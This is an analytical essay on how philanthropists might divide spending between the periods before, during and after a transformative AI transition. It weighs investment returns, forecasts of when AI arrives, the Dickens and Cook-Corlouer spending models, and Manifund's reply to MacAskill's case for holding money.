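# Dividing altruistic effort between the periods before and after a transformative AI transition, under moral and empirical uncertainty

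## The question and the distinctions it needs

Some philanthropists, and many of the people who advise them, expect artificial intelligence to change the world drastically within years or decades. They must decide how much of their money and working time to use before that change and how much to keep for use during or after it. A foundation that spends everything early may have nothing left when money can do the most, but if it waits, other people may already have made the important decisions, or money may no longer buy what it used to.

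The transition is the period in which AI comes to substitute for most human cognitive labour, changing institutions as a result. On many accounts its core is an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research drives very fast AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, explains why the change could be so fast. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If early-2025 trends continued until AI research effort matched human effort, AI effort would then keep growing at least 25-fold a year. Total effort would grow slowly while AI contributed little, then at close to the AI rate once AI's contribution rivalled that of humans. On the paper's model, a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to roughly double every year, and even its conservative scenario has effort growing fivefold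 a year. These figures are extrapolations, and the paper concedes that progress could stall. Even allowing for laboratory experiments that can't be sped up, it considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not once AI can substitute for human researchers.

### Before, during and after

*A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and Ben_West, 2025) divides time into a "normal(ish)" era before transformative AI and a "transformed" era after it. Lizka and Ben_West call the post rough notes from a two-day sprint. They expect the world to get gradually stranger, and predictions to get worse, the further ahead one looks, with no sharp boundary between the eras. Two eras are enough for their question of whether present-day work for animals will still help once the world has changed.

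Distinguishing only between before and after the transition is not enough for deciding when to spend money. During the transition, unlike before it, AI labour may be plentiful and cheap, while many decisions with lasting effects are still open. Later, some of those decisions may be locked in, meaning that they are very hard to reverse. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that most philanthropic money should be spent during this middle period. An argument against saving money until after the transition therefore does not count against their proposal.

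The borders between these periods are blurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people could agree in advance on a marker for the start, such as the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. The end has no marker as obvious, but "after" loosely begins when the new institutions are stable enough for a donor to plan around. The middle period could also be short for the organisations that would have to act in it. A foundation whose board meets quarterly would meet forty times during a ten-year explosion and twelve times during a three-year one.

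### When a donor pays and when the good arrives

People who argue about "helping before or after AI" often conflate when a donor spends a resource with when somebody benefits. Four cases show how these dates can differ.

| Use of the resource | When the donor spends | When most of the benefit falls |
|---|---|---|
| Buying malaria nets now | Before | Before |
| Working now on rules for resources in space | Before | During and after |
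| Investing money, then hiring AI researchers in the explosion | During | During and after |
| Keeping money for a settled later world | After | After |

A malaria net protects a child for a few years, and the donor can count on that protection without any theory of what AI will do. (If the child survives, the rest of her life may of course run through the transition and past it. Whether to credit the net with those years depends on what one expects the later world to be like.)

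Rules for space are the opposite case. Hardly anyone needs them today, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a country or company that reached off-world resources first could turn a temporary technical lead into a huge material advantage, and that agreements made beforehand might prevent this. The paper predicted major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and notes that the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years effectively unchanged. So the work has to be done early, although any benefit would come late.

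In the third case, the donor buys shares now, sells them when AI systems can do research under direction, and pays for large amounts of work on problems such as defences against engineered pathogens. In the fourth, the donor cares about wild animals. Lizka and Ben_West suspect that farming will fade in a transformed world and that people will keep animals around mostly out of attachment to nature, in which case wild animals would be the most likely to suffer. A donor who found this persuasive but had no idea what would help might keep the money until they could observe the transformed world.

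The third column of the table records when a donor intends the benefit to occur, but the donor can be wrong about when it will. A campaign that persuades McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs appears to improve conditions for hens for decades, but Lizka and Ben_West doubt that the company would honour the pledge, or even exist, in a radically different economy. If Lizka and Ben_West are right, the campaign is much more like the malaria nets than its supporters think, and its supporters should count only the years before the change.

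### What a donor can store

Held resources are resources that a donor keeps for use during or after the transition instead of spending before it. Money is the easiest kind to hold, and if left invested for twenty years it usually grows. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord uses this to show how labour, too, can be moved through time. Someone works for an hour and puts the wages in an investment fund that earns a few per cent a year above inflation, and two or three decades later the proceeds buy two hours of somebody else's work.

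A researcher can't save an hour of this year's labour to use later. She can carry its value forward only by turning it into something else, such as wages (Ord's example), skill or other people's commitment. Ord thinks an early hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he adds that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

Organisations present a similar difficulty. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, points out that a new organisation needs time to work out what to do, build trust among its staff, and gain legitimacy with outsiders. Donors need practice as well. The post claims that these things take calendar time, in which case a donor with ten times as much money in 2030 could not use it to make up for the lost years. It mostly asserts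 this without demonstrating it, and how far very capable AI could shorten such processes is an open question. Still, anyone who plans to give away a large fortune quickly needs an answer to this objection.

Political access and reputation are harder to classify. Ord counts gaining political influence as self-improvement, by which he means a lasting gain in capacity that needs little upkeep. But he was writing in 2014 about risk from AI that would mostly arrive 25 to 35 years later, and influence lasts only while the institutions in which someone holds it still matter. The influence of machine learning researchers may not last. They can now sway AI companies by choosing whom to work for, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that they form a union that refuses to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. It also warns that they will lose most of this power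 once AI has automated their work. Upkeep would not prevent that loss, though a reputation with a government ministry might last longer if the ministry survives the transition with its powers intact.

A donor who has only money can at least wait, but much of what a civil servant, a well-known scientist or a campaigner with good contacts has to give may lose its value whether or not they use it.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

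A donor facing this choice has empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the facts. Nobody knows when the transition will come, how fast it will go, or whether it will come at all. Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, but Ord can't rule out its arrival within nine months. Philosophers describe this kind of uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1.

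Picking the most likely date and planning as if it were certain would be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates why with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, then B and C are each worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 and A is worth 90, so she should prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug. These totals are the options' expected utilities, calculated by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. The orthodox rule for acting under empirical uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. For the same reason, a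 donor might choose a mixed plan that isn't ideal for any particular arrival date.

Moral uncertainty is different, because more evidence about AI would not remove it. The essay *making decisions under moral uncertainty* uses the example of whether the wellbeing of future generations matters morally. Even if two donors agree on every forecast, one who thinks it doesn't matter will see little point in a space treaty that does nothing for people now alive, while one who gives future people full weight may think the treaty worth more than any number of nets.

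Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in one moral view and 0.4 in another. She could score each option on both views and take an average weighted by her credences, or she could give 60% of her budget to what the first view recommends and 40% to the second. Both rules sound reasonable, but they can give very different answers, and she may be unsure which is right. Uncertainty about which rule to use for turning uncertain beliefs into a decision is called meta-uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as unclear how, or whether, expected utility theory, the orthodox rule, extends to uncertainty about morality itself.

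### Equal value at the margin

Without moral uncertainty, the problem would have a familiar solution. Most uses of money show diminishing returns because donors fund the best opportunities first. The next decision depends on marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or work given what everyone is already spending. Suppose a donor has a budget M, spends x before the transition, and holds the rest, and each held dollar grows into g dollars. Let B be the good that early spending does and D the good that spending during the transition does.

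Total good = B(x) + D(g(M − x))

Gain from moving one more dollar to early spending = B′(x) − g · D′(g(M − x))

At the best split, B′(x) = g · D′(g(M − x))

B′ and D′ are the marginal values. The donor moves money towards the period where the next dollar adds more value, after allowing for growth, until it adds the same value in both. If one period still offers more after receiving the whole budget, the donor spends everything there. The following figures are invented for illustration, and the second column already includes investment growth.

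| | Good done if spent before | Good done if held and spent during |
|---|---|---|
| First million | 12 | 9 |
| Second million | 10 | 8 |
| Third million | 8 | 7 |
| Fourth million | 6 | 6 |
| Fifth million | 4 | 5 |

A donor with eight million should put four million in each period, for a total of 66. Moving one million from the later period to the earlier one loses 6 and gains 4, while moving one million the other way loses 6 and gains 5.

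Large funders do reason like this. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes an idealised exercise in which it ranks all possible grants by cost-effectiveness and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. The cost-effectiveness of the last grant it can afford is its "bar", which falls when it has more money. Coefficient Giving lowered its bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x as it scaled up its global health and wellbeing work, so each dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It expected this bar to roughly match the cost-effectiveness of the last grant that the charity evaluator GiveWell would make with extra funding.

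The same reasoning applies across years. Open Philanthropy modelled how fast to spend, accounting for how quickly opportunities worsen as a year's spending rises, how they decline over time as the world improves, how fast other donors will increase their spending, and what its own assets will earn. It found that a range of spending levels were almost equally good. Small errors near the best split also matter little in the invented table, where misplacing a million loses only one or two points out of 66.

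All of this depends on a single measure of good, such as the funder's dollars given to a person on 50,000 a year. Donors who disagree about the measure cannot use the same table. Suppose a second donor cares much more about people who will live after the transition, and so multiplies the whole right-hand column by ten. If that column keeps falling at the same pace, even the eighth million held does 20 units of good by her measure, against 12 for the first million spent early, so she should hold all her money. Both donors have equalised marginal value as far as they can, but they started from different worldviews, which are packages of moral and empirical beliefs that each yield a ranking of ways to do good.

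Averaging the two tables sensibly requires an exchange rate between the two donors' units. Multiplying every figure in one table by 100 leaves its rankings and best split unchanged, so the table still expresses the same worldview, but the average changes, and the best split according to the average can change too. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* doubts that an exchange rate exists for worldviews that disagree about what kind of thing matters at all. It gives this as its main reason for dividing money among several worldviews, while conceding that the doubt is philosophically controversial. Each donor can still use diminishing returns to decide how to spend a budget within her own worldview, but a donor who finds both worldviews credible can't use them to decide how large each budget should be.

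## When to spend if the arrival date is unknown

The rule of equal marginal value was based on the assumptions that the donor knows how much a held dollar will grow and that she can still spend it when the time comes, but a donor who doesn't know when the transition will arrive doesn't know either of these things.

### When holding a dollar beats spending it

Suppose she is deciding about a single dollar. If she spends it now, it does m1 units of good, where m1 is the marginal value of money today. If she holds it, it grows into R dollars, each of which does m2 units of good at the later date. But by then the money may be gone, or someone else may control it, or it may buy nothing useful. Let s be 0 if any of those things has happened and 1 otherwise. The held dollar then does s × R × m2 units of good, so she should hold it if

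Expected value of s × R × (m2/m1) > 1

She has to take the expectation of the whole product, because the factors move together. Here is an invented case with two equally likely scenarios. In one, an AI boom multiplies her shares by four, but the transition comes so fast that she never gets to spend them. In the other, the shares grow by half, she can spend all of it, and a dollar does as much good as it does today. The expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so she should spend now. If she averages each factor separately, she gets 0.5 × 2.75 × 1, or about 1.4, and wrongly decides to hold. It's an easy mistake to make, since AI shares may well do best in the very scenarios where the transition comes soonest. (If she is unsure about m1 too, she should compare the expected value of s × R × m2 with the expected value of m1. Averaging the ratio m2/m1 would give too much weight to scenarios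 in which m1 happens to be tiny.)

The same test works one year at a time. With a 5% return and a 5% yearly chance of losing the use of the money, holding it for another year multiplies its expected value by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so spending now is slightly better. If the marginal value of money also rises by 3% a year, the product is about 1.03 and holding is better. Modest changes in guesses that nobody can check can therefore reverse the answer.

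Waiting can raise or lower m2. A donor who waits will know more and should make fewer bad grants. A later catastrophe would also destroy a better-off world, and *Giving now vs later for existential risk*, an analysis of donations against threats to humanity's survival, finds that giving later looks better if wellbeing rises with wealth. It also considers that the rest of the world may come to spend heavily on these threats, which would lower m2 given diminishing returns. MacAskill and Davidson favour holding, which is right only if R and m2 are high enough to outweigh all the scenarios in which s is 0.

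### Two models of a spending schedule

A large funder has to choose a whole schedule, and each grant changes the value of the next one. In 2021 Michael Dickens, who had already studied the timing of donations, built a simple model of that problem. It treats everyone who funds AI safety research as one donor with a fixed amount of capital. Once a decade the donor decides how much to spend on research, and invests the rest. At some unknown date artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, arrives. Making it safe takes an unknown amount of research. If the donor has paid for enough by then, humanity survives and the leftover capital goes to whatever good things the new world offers. If not, everyone dies. The donor picks the schedule that maximises

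Sum over all decades of (chance that AGI arrives in that decade) × (chance that the research done so far is enough) × log(capital left)

Spending more in an early decade raises the middle factor from then on and lowers the last one. Because value depends on the logarithm of the leftover capital, each doubling of that capital adds the same amount of value. The distributions for the arrival date and the amount of research needed both have long tails, so a donor whose median estimate puts arrival thirty years away still gives some weight to it being three hundred years away.

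Dickens's model supported the intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending, even after accounting for compound interest. With a median AGI date near 2050, which surveys of the time suggested, the best schedule peaked at about 3% of capital a year. With a median only a decade away, the best schedule was 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI still hadn't come. With a median a century away, it was to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

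The low spending percentages are less reliable. In an earlier version of the model, which gave no value to leftover capital, the donor spent much more each decade, and sometimes everything. The model also assumes that money can be turned into research instantly and at any scale, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, left out the leftover capital and added a good deal else. Their single funder maximises the probability that AGI goes well, and buys two things to that end. Research is the ability to make AGI safe given full control over it. Influence is the degree of control over how companies develop it. Write M for money, K for the stock of research, I for the stock of influence, and x and y for yearly spending on research and influence. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, the equations are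 roughly

Yearly change in M = r × M − x − y

Yearly change in K = x^0.3 − 0.03 × K

Yearly change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The exponents on x and y are small, so returns diminish steeply, and doubling research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Half of the funder's influence decays in under three years, because the AI developers it can sway may fall behind others. The factor c stands for competition. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much. Research and influence combine into "preparedness". The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so an extra unit helps most in the middle of the curve and hardly at all at either end. The funder averages this chance over all possible arrival dates, discounting by 2% a year for other disasters that would make the work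 pointless.

The best schedules for 2022–2030 spent these average shares of capital each year:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

(Those two cases have ranges because Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for each.) They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year.

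If the problem is harder, a funder should spend faster if AGI is near and slower if it is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains why. Early dollars achieve little on the flat left end of the curve, so a funder with decades to go does better to let its money grow until it can reach the steep part. A funder with only eight years doesn't have time to wait. For a similar reason, a funder that starts with more money should spend a larger share of it each year.

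The schedule also speeds up if returns diminish less steeply, if the discount rate is higher, or if research is a poor substitute for influence, and it slows down if the funder's money grows more slowly. These sensitivities matter because the model has about forty inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In an addendum that varies nearly all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, the best constant rate is only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan is about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The addendum used few samples, but it suggests that the 35% rate applies to a funder who knows that AGI is near and the problem is hard.

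Cook and Corlouer's main results assume that AGI comes without warning. They also tried adding a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is close and can spend some of its remaining money. If it can spend a tenth of its money over six months, the value of the objective rises by 36% and, to their surprise, the best rate of spending before the alarm also rises. I would not rely on this result, or on any comparison of spending before and after the alarm, because the model raises spending to a different power in each period, which makes the comparison depend on whether money is counted in dollars or in millions.

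Both models use outdated inputs, so neither is a sound basis for a spending rate in 2026. Dickens used a median arrival date of about 2050. Cook and Corlouer used 2040 as their middle case and assumed the funder had $4 billion. More than half of the wealth behind that estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published.

Some of the qualitative results are more robust. Both models recommend faster spending when AGI is likely to come sooner, though they maximise different things. The gains Cook and Corlouer find over spending a flat 4% a year are also much larger when AGI is near (12–39%) than when the median is 2050 (2–12%), so a poor schedule does the most harm when time is short. The models disagree about how much to spend. For a median roughly a decade away, one gives 5% a year and the other 25–35%, and much of that gap comes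 from modelling choices, such as whether leftover money has any value.

Neither model gives much guidance on spending during the transition. In Dickens's model, research stops when AGI arrives. The fire alarm period in Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model comes closest, but they assumed that doubling research spending then would add only about 3.5% to the research done, because only a few people inside the leading laboratory could do useful work. They add that anyone who expects a slower transition, with capable AI tools for hire, could set these returns much higher. MacAskill and Davidson expect something like that, so their disagreement with the 2022 model is largely about the returns to research spending during the transition.

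### Which work to do first

People who give time instead of money must choose what to work on first. Ord argued in 2014 that direct work on a risk suffers from "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that the industry would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

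Other work is worth more the earlier it happens, including changing a movement's direction, building skills and recruiting people. Ord also mentions serial depth, meaning that some research has stages people must complete in order, so adding staff at the end won't make up for a late start. He was least certain of this argument because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on steering and growth and leave most direct research until later, apart from early research that helps a field learn what matters or gain academic respect.

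Dickens got a more extreme version of the same advice when he applied his model to labour. If the field has 1% of the labour it needs, capacity grows by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050, then in the model everyone should build capacity until 2050 and only then start research. This leaves a 50% chance that AGI arrives before any research begins, but waiting loses little in those cases because so small a field would have had little chance of success anyway. Dickens wasn't sure that he had modelled labour correctly.

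Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, objected that uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for direct work now. His reason was that only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives early, while many more people will be able to work on AI that arrives late. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later").

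If nobody knows how hard a problem is, he reasoned, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. The value of one more unit is then proportional to 1 divided by that total. This gives

Value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant if it came soon, and that the later problem would attract 10 times as much total work before its deadline. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at AI coming soon came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at it coming later, even though AI was much less likely to come soon.

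That calculation assumes that work today attracts no further work, whereas Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that it attracts a great deal. If effort on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already done, adding 1% to the total today adds 1% to the total at the deadline, whenever the deadline falls. The comparison then depends on the probability and the amount of past work. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the earlier one. Work on the earlier problem was therefore worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on the later one, which made later work about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates were very loose (guesses for the ratio of total work ran from 1.4 to 30), and swapping one colleague's numbers for another's could reverse the result.

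Cotton-Barratt used "soon" to mean before about 2035. If his other median estimates are unchanged, soon-work comes out ahead in both models for anyone who thinks arrival by 2035 is more than a third as likely as arrival in the following fifty years. Many forecasters now put that ratio well above a third. But the other medians have probably changed too. A lot of recent safety research is about systems much like today's, so preparation for early arrival may no longer be more neglected than preparation for later arrival.

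### How far the forecasts disagree

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the shortest AI timelines. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, compared three ways of predicting this milestone, based on the length of coding tasks AI could complete, how much it sped up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. They found that all three gave similar dates, but conceded that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Halstead thought the model overconfident and lowered its probabilities to 60% by January 2030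 and 80% by January 2035.

By November the forecasts had changed again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's whole human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

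Others who saw the same evidence changed their forecasts less. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejected the method. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real tasks than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

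Broader groups of forecasters give later dates. In July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032. Cook and Corlouer had found a median of 2040 there in October 2022. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, Ord said transformative AI was likely a decade away, with an 80% range of three to 100 years.

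Some of these people are predicting different events. The Institute's definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a company could automate its own research well before that. But the forecasts differ by more than definitions can explain, and the difference matters for the holding condition. If the transition comes in 2027, investments have about a year to grow, R is close to 1, and holding is better only if money will do more good later. If it comes in 2050, a 5% return gives an R of about 3.2, but the money has to stay safe and usable for 24 years.

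The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Several people called for a slowdown in 2026. According to Zvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If governments or companies agreed to one, investments would have more time to grow before the transition, and slow projects would have more time to finish. A donor who takes such calls seriously should therefore expect somewhat later dates than the AI Futures forecasts give. She might also fund work that makes a slowdown more likely, an option Cook and Corlouer left out by treating the arrival date as independent of spending.

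### Whether long-timeline work can wait

Many people argue that disagreement about the arrival date hardly matters for what to do now. Work that prepares for an early transition has to happen now, while there will be time for everything else later if the transition is far off. On this view, people should do the short-timeline work first and switch to other work if the transition doesn't come soon.

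For work that is quick to do, this is a good argument. It fails for projects that need many years in sequence, and one can work out by how much. Suppose a project takes L years and is worth V if it finishes before the transition. If it starts now, it succeeds when the transition is more than L years away. If it starts after a wait of w years, the transition has to be more than L + w years away. The wait therefore costs

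V × (chance that the transition arrives between L and L + w years from now)

Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year project has a 55% chance of finishing in time if it starts today and a 45% chance if it starts in three years. Waiting lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, which is 18% of the project's expected value. That loss may be worth accepting for three years of urgent work. But the loss is larger if the project compounds. A movement that grows by 15% a year will be about a third smaller on any given later date if it starts three years late, unless it would have stopped growing by then.

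The person who waits also gets no clear signal to switch. She learns that the timeline was long only as the years pass, and by the time she is confident of it, too little time may remain for a ten-year project.

Ord's examples are of this slow kind. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. He hesitated to write his book *The Precipice* because AGI might come too soon for it to be worth writing, but was later glad he wrote it. He picked these successes in hindsight, in a world where AGI did not come early, so they show that slow projects can succeed but not how often they do. His estimate for a new book is more useful. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the risk of being too late removes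 only about a fifth of the book's expected value. The same book would have a much lower expected value under the AI Futures forecast for 2027.

The decision depends on both the probability of each scenario and leverage, the good that a given resource can do if that scenario occurs. Leverage is often high for early arrival, because few people are preparing for it, today's AI is a better guide to what will arrive, and work designed for early arrival often still helps if the transition comes late. But leverage can also be higher for late arrival, since a junior researcher will have more influence in fifteen years than in two, and some policies have no chance under the current government.

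Which arrival dates to prioritize also depends on how dangerous each seems. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely unless AI takes the world by surprise should concentrate on early arrival, where most of the risk lies. But if early arrival seems almost certain to end badly, there is a reason to work on later dates, where effort could still change the outcome. Cook and Corlouer found that betting on later dates is rarely worthwhile for a funder who expects AGI soon. It was worthwhile when the chance of success was very low but would rise steeply within a few decades, other risks were small, and influence either stayed affordable or mattered little.

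Ord would plan for the whole range of dates. He points out that even Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, spread his estimate widely earlier in 2026: 28% for AI as good as top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later still. On those estimates, a plan built only for the most likely term had about a two-in-three chance of being built for the wrong one. By 2035 different companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and AI may have put many people out of work, so Ord would put less effort into plans that depend on who holds power today. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also warns against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

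Ord thinks that the world at large prepares too little for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. When someone's best option seems to be a project that takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. This guess applies to individuals, who mostly have to choose one project. A foundation can fund urgent safety research and a new academic field in the same year, so it only has to decide how much to give each.

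## Holding money for the intelligence explosion: the argument and the objections

Besides choosing what to fund now, a foundation has to decide how much of its money to leave invested. In July 2026 MacAskill and Davidson argued on Forethought's podcast that a large donor should hold most of hers and spend it during the intelligence explosion. They were discussing research at an early stage. Their case has four premises:

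1. Money invested in AI can plausibly grow 10 to 100 times in value.
2. AGI is not a deadline by which a donor must have spent everything. Money will still be useful during the intelligence explosion.
3. Once AI systems can fully replace human workers, organisations will no longer be held back by how fast they can hire.
4. Cheap cognitive labour will upset prices, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find extraordinary bargains.

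In the holding condition, high returns make R large, s is more likely to be 1 if AGI is not a deadline, and easy hiring and bargains raise m2.

Manifund published a reply in August after seeing a draft of the argument. It reports that MacAskill would have a large donor give away about 5% of her current budget by the end of 2029, while Manifund thinks she should give more like 30–50%. For a donor with $10 billion, that is $500 million versus $3–5 billion. Averaged over the period from August to the end of 2029, it is about 1.5% of the budget a year versus 9–15%.

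The lower rate is less eccentric than it sounds. MacAskill's earlier paper *When should an effective altruist donate* points out that people think it normal for foundations and universities to spend close to the legal minimum of 5% of their endowments, which amounts to assuming that later gifts do at least as much good as present ones. But 1.5% a year is well below that minimum, so a donor following the draft would have to keep most of her money outside an ordinary American private foundation.

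### Returns of 10 to 100 times

Shares have grown by about 6.68% a year after inflation, according to *How to vastly increase your charitable impact*, a post in favour of investing for decades before giving. At that rate, money takes 36 years to grow tenfold and 71 years to grow a hundredfold. To do this within five years, a donor would need to earn 58% a year for tenfold growth or 151% a year for a hundredfold.

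MacAskill thinks such returns are possible because the market doesn't seem to have priced in what AI will do. One reader of Manifund's post replied that anyone who could earn them so easily, with little risk of loss, ought to launch a competitor to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. This is a little unfair, because a donor who buys shares in chipmakers needs only a correct opinion about AI that most investors don't yet share, not skill at trading. But she does have to be correct, and the argument for holding is much weaker if 10 to 100 times is her return when things go well rather than the return she should expect on average.

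Returns at the top of that range also require a very different world. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) uses valuations that put OpenAI and Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion combined. If both grew a hundredfold, they would be worth $175 trillion, roughly a third of all the wealth in the world today, and it's hard to see how that could happen unless AI had already made the world much richer. What a donor's money can buy would have changed by then too.

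### Other donors will be richer too

Manifund accepts that AI investments could do very well, but objects that the people who will give alongside this donor own the same investments. It says that few donors both expect the singularity in 2029 and keep their money in cash, while many have promised to give away shares in Anthropic or OpenAI that they can't yet sell.

Ransohoff estimated the size of these promised fortunes at May 2026 valuations:

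| Source of the money | How she got the figure | Philanthropic assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a stake of about 13% in a company worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate, raised cautiously for the higher valuation | about $60 billion |

The total is about $370 billion. If the owners give away 10% a year, that adds $37 billion to the roughly $600 billion that Americans already give annually. If the companies double in value and the owners give 15% a year because they are especially worried about the transition, the new money comes to around $100 billion a year.

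Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, found the rough size reasonable in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, but warned that everything depends on the valuations of two volatile companies. Reich doubted the rate of giving. He said wealthy people in earlier booms gave away 1–1.5% a year, which would produce only about $4–6 billion a year from $370 billion. The Giving Pledge, begun in 2010, is a public promise by very rich people to donate most of their fortunes. Two advisers to technology donors, writing in Fortune (2026), call the follow-through underwhelming, and Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, cites the same record as a reason not to rely on Ransohoff's numbers. *What if the third wave is a puddle* describes charities rushing to prepare for sums that may turn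 out much smaller than they plan for.

Manifund illustrates its objection with a donor who has $1 billion. This year her billion would be half of all the philanthropic funding in the example. She waits instead, and it grows to $10 billion. Meanwhile $100 billion a year of other people's money, also in AI shares, has grown tenfold and become available, so she is giving $10 billion into a pool of a trillion dollars a year. Manifund assumes that the good a donor does is proportional to her share of the total:

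Spend now: 1 ÷ 2 = 50% of the total

Hold, then spend: 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% of the total

By waiting she does a fiftieth as much good. How bad the result is depends on the size of the later pool:

| Later pool, per year | Her share with $10 billion | Good done, compared with spending now |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion, as Manifund supposes | 1% | 0.02 |
| $370 billion, ten times Ransohoff's lower figure | 2.7% | 0.05 |
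| $100 billion, if a tenth of Manifund's pool goes to her field | 10% | 0.2 |
| $20 billion, if only today's giving grows tenfold | 50% | 1 |

The last row shows that she loses by waiting because other donors have money that they aren't spending now and will spend later, not because their money grows as fast as hers. If everybody's giving grew tenfold, her share would stay the same and she would have no reason to prefer either date. The trillion-dollar figure is also on the high side. Ransohoff reaches $100 billion only by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic have already doubled in value, so if Manifund took its $100 billion from that estimate, multiplying it by ten assumes twentyfold growth. The figure also covers giving to every cause, whereas a donor whose billion is half of a pool must be working in a fairly small field.

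Doubts about whether the new money will be spent can favour either holding or spending now, depending on the reason. If the owners never give it away, or the companies fail, the later pool stays small and holding looks better. If the owners are only slow, today's pool stays small while the later one grows, and spending now looks even better. According to Reich, the OpenAI Foundation has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. That is less than half a per cent of Ransohoff's estimate of its assets, so for now it is behaving much like the donor MacAskill has in mind.

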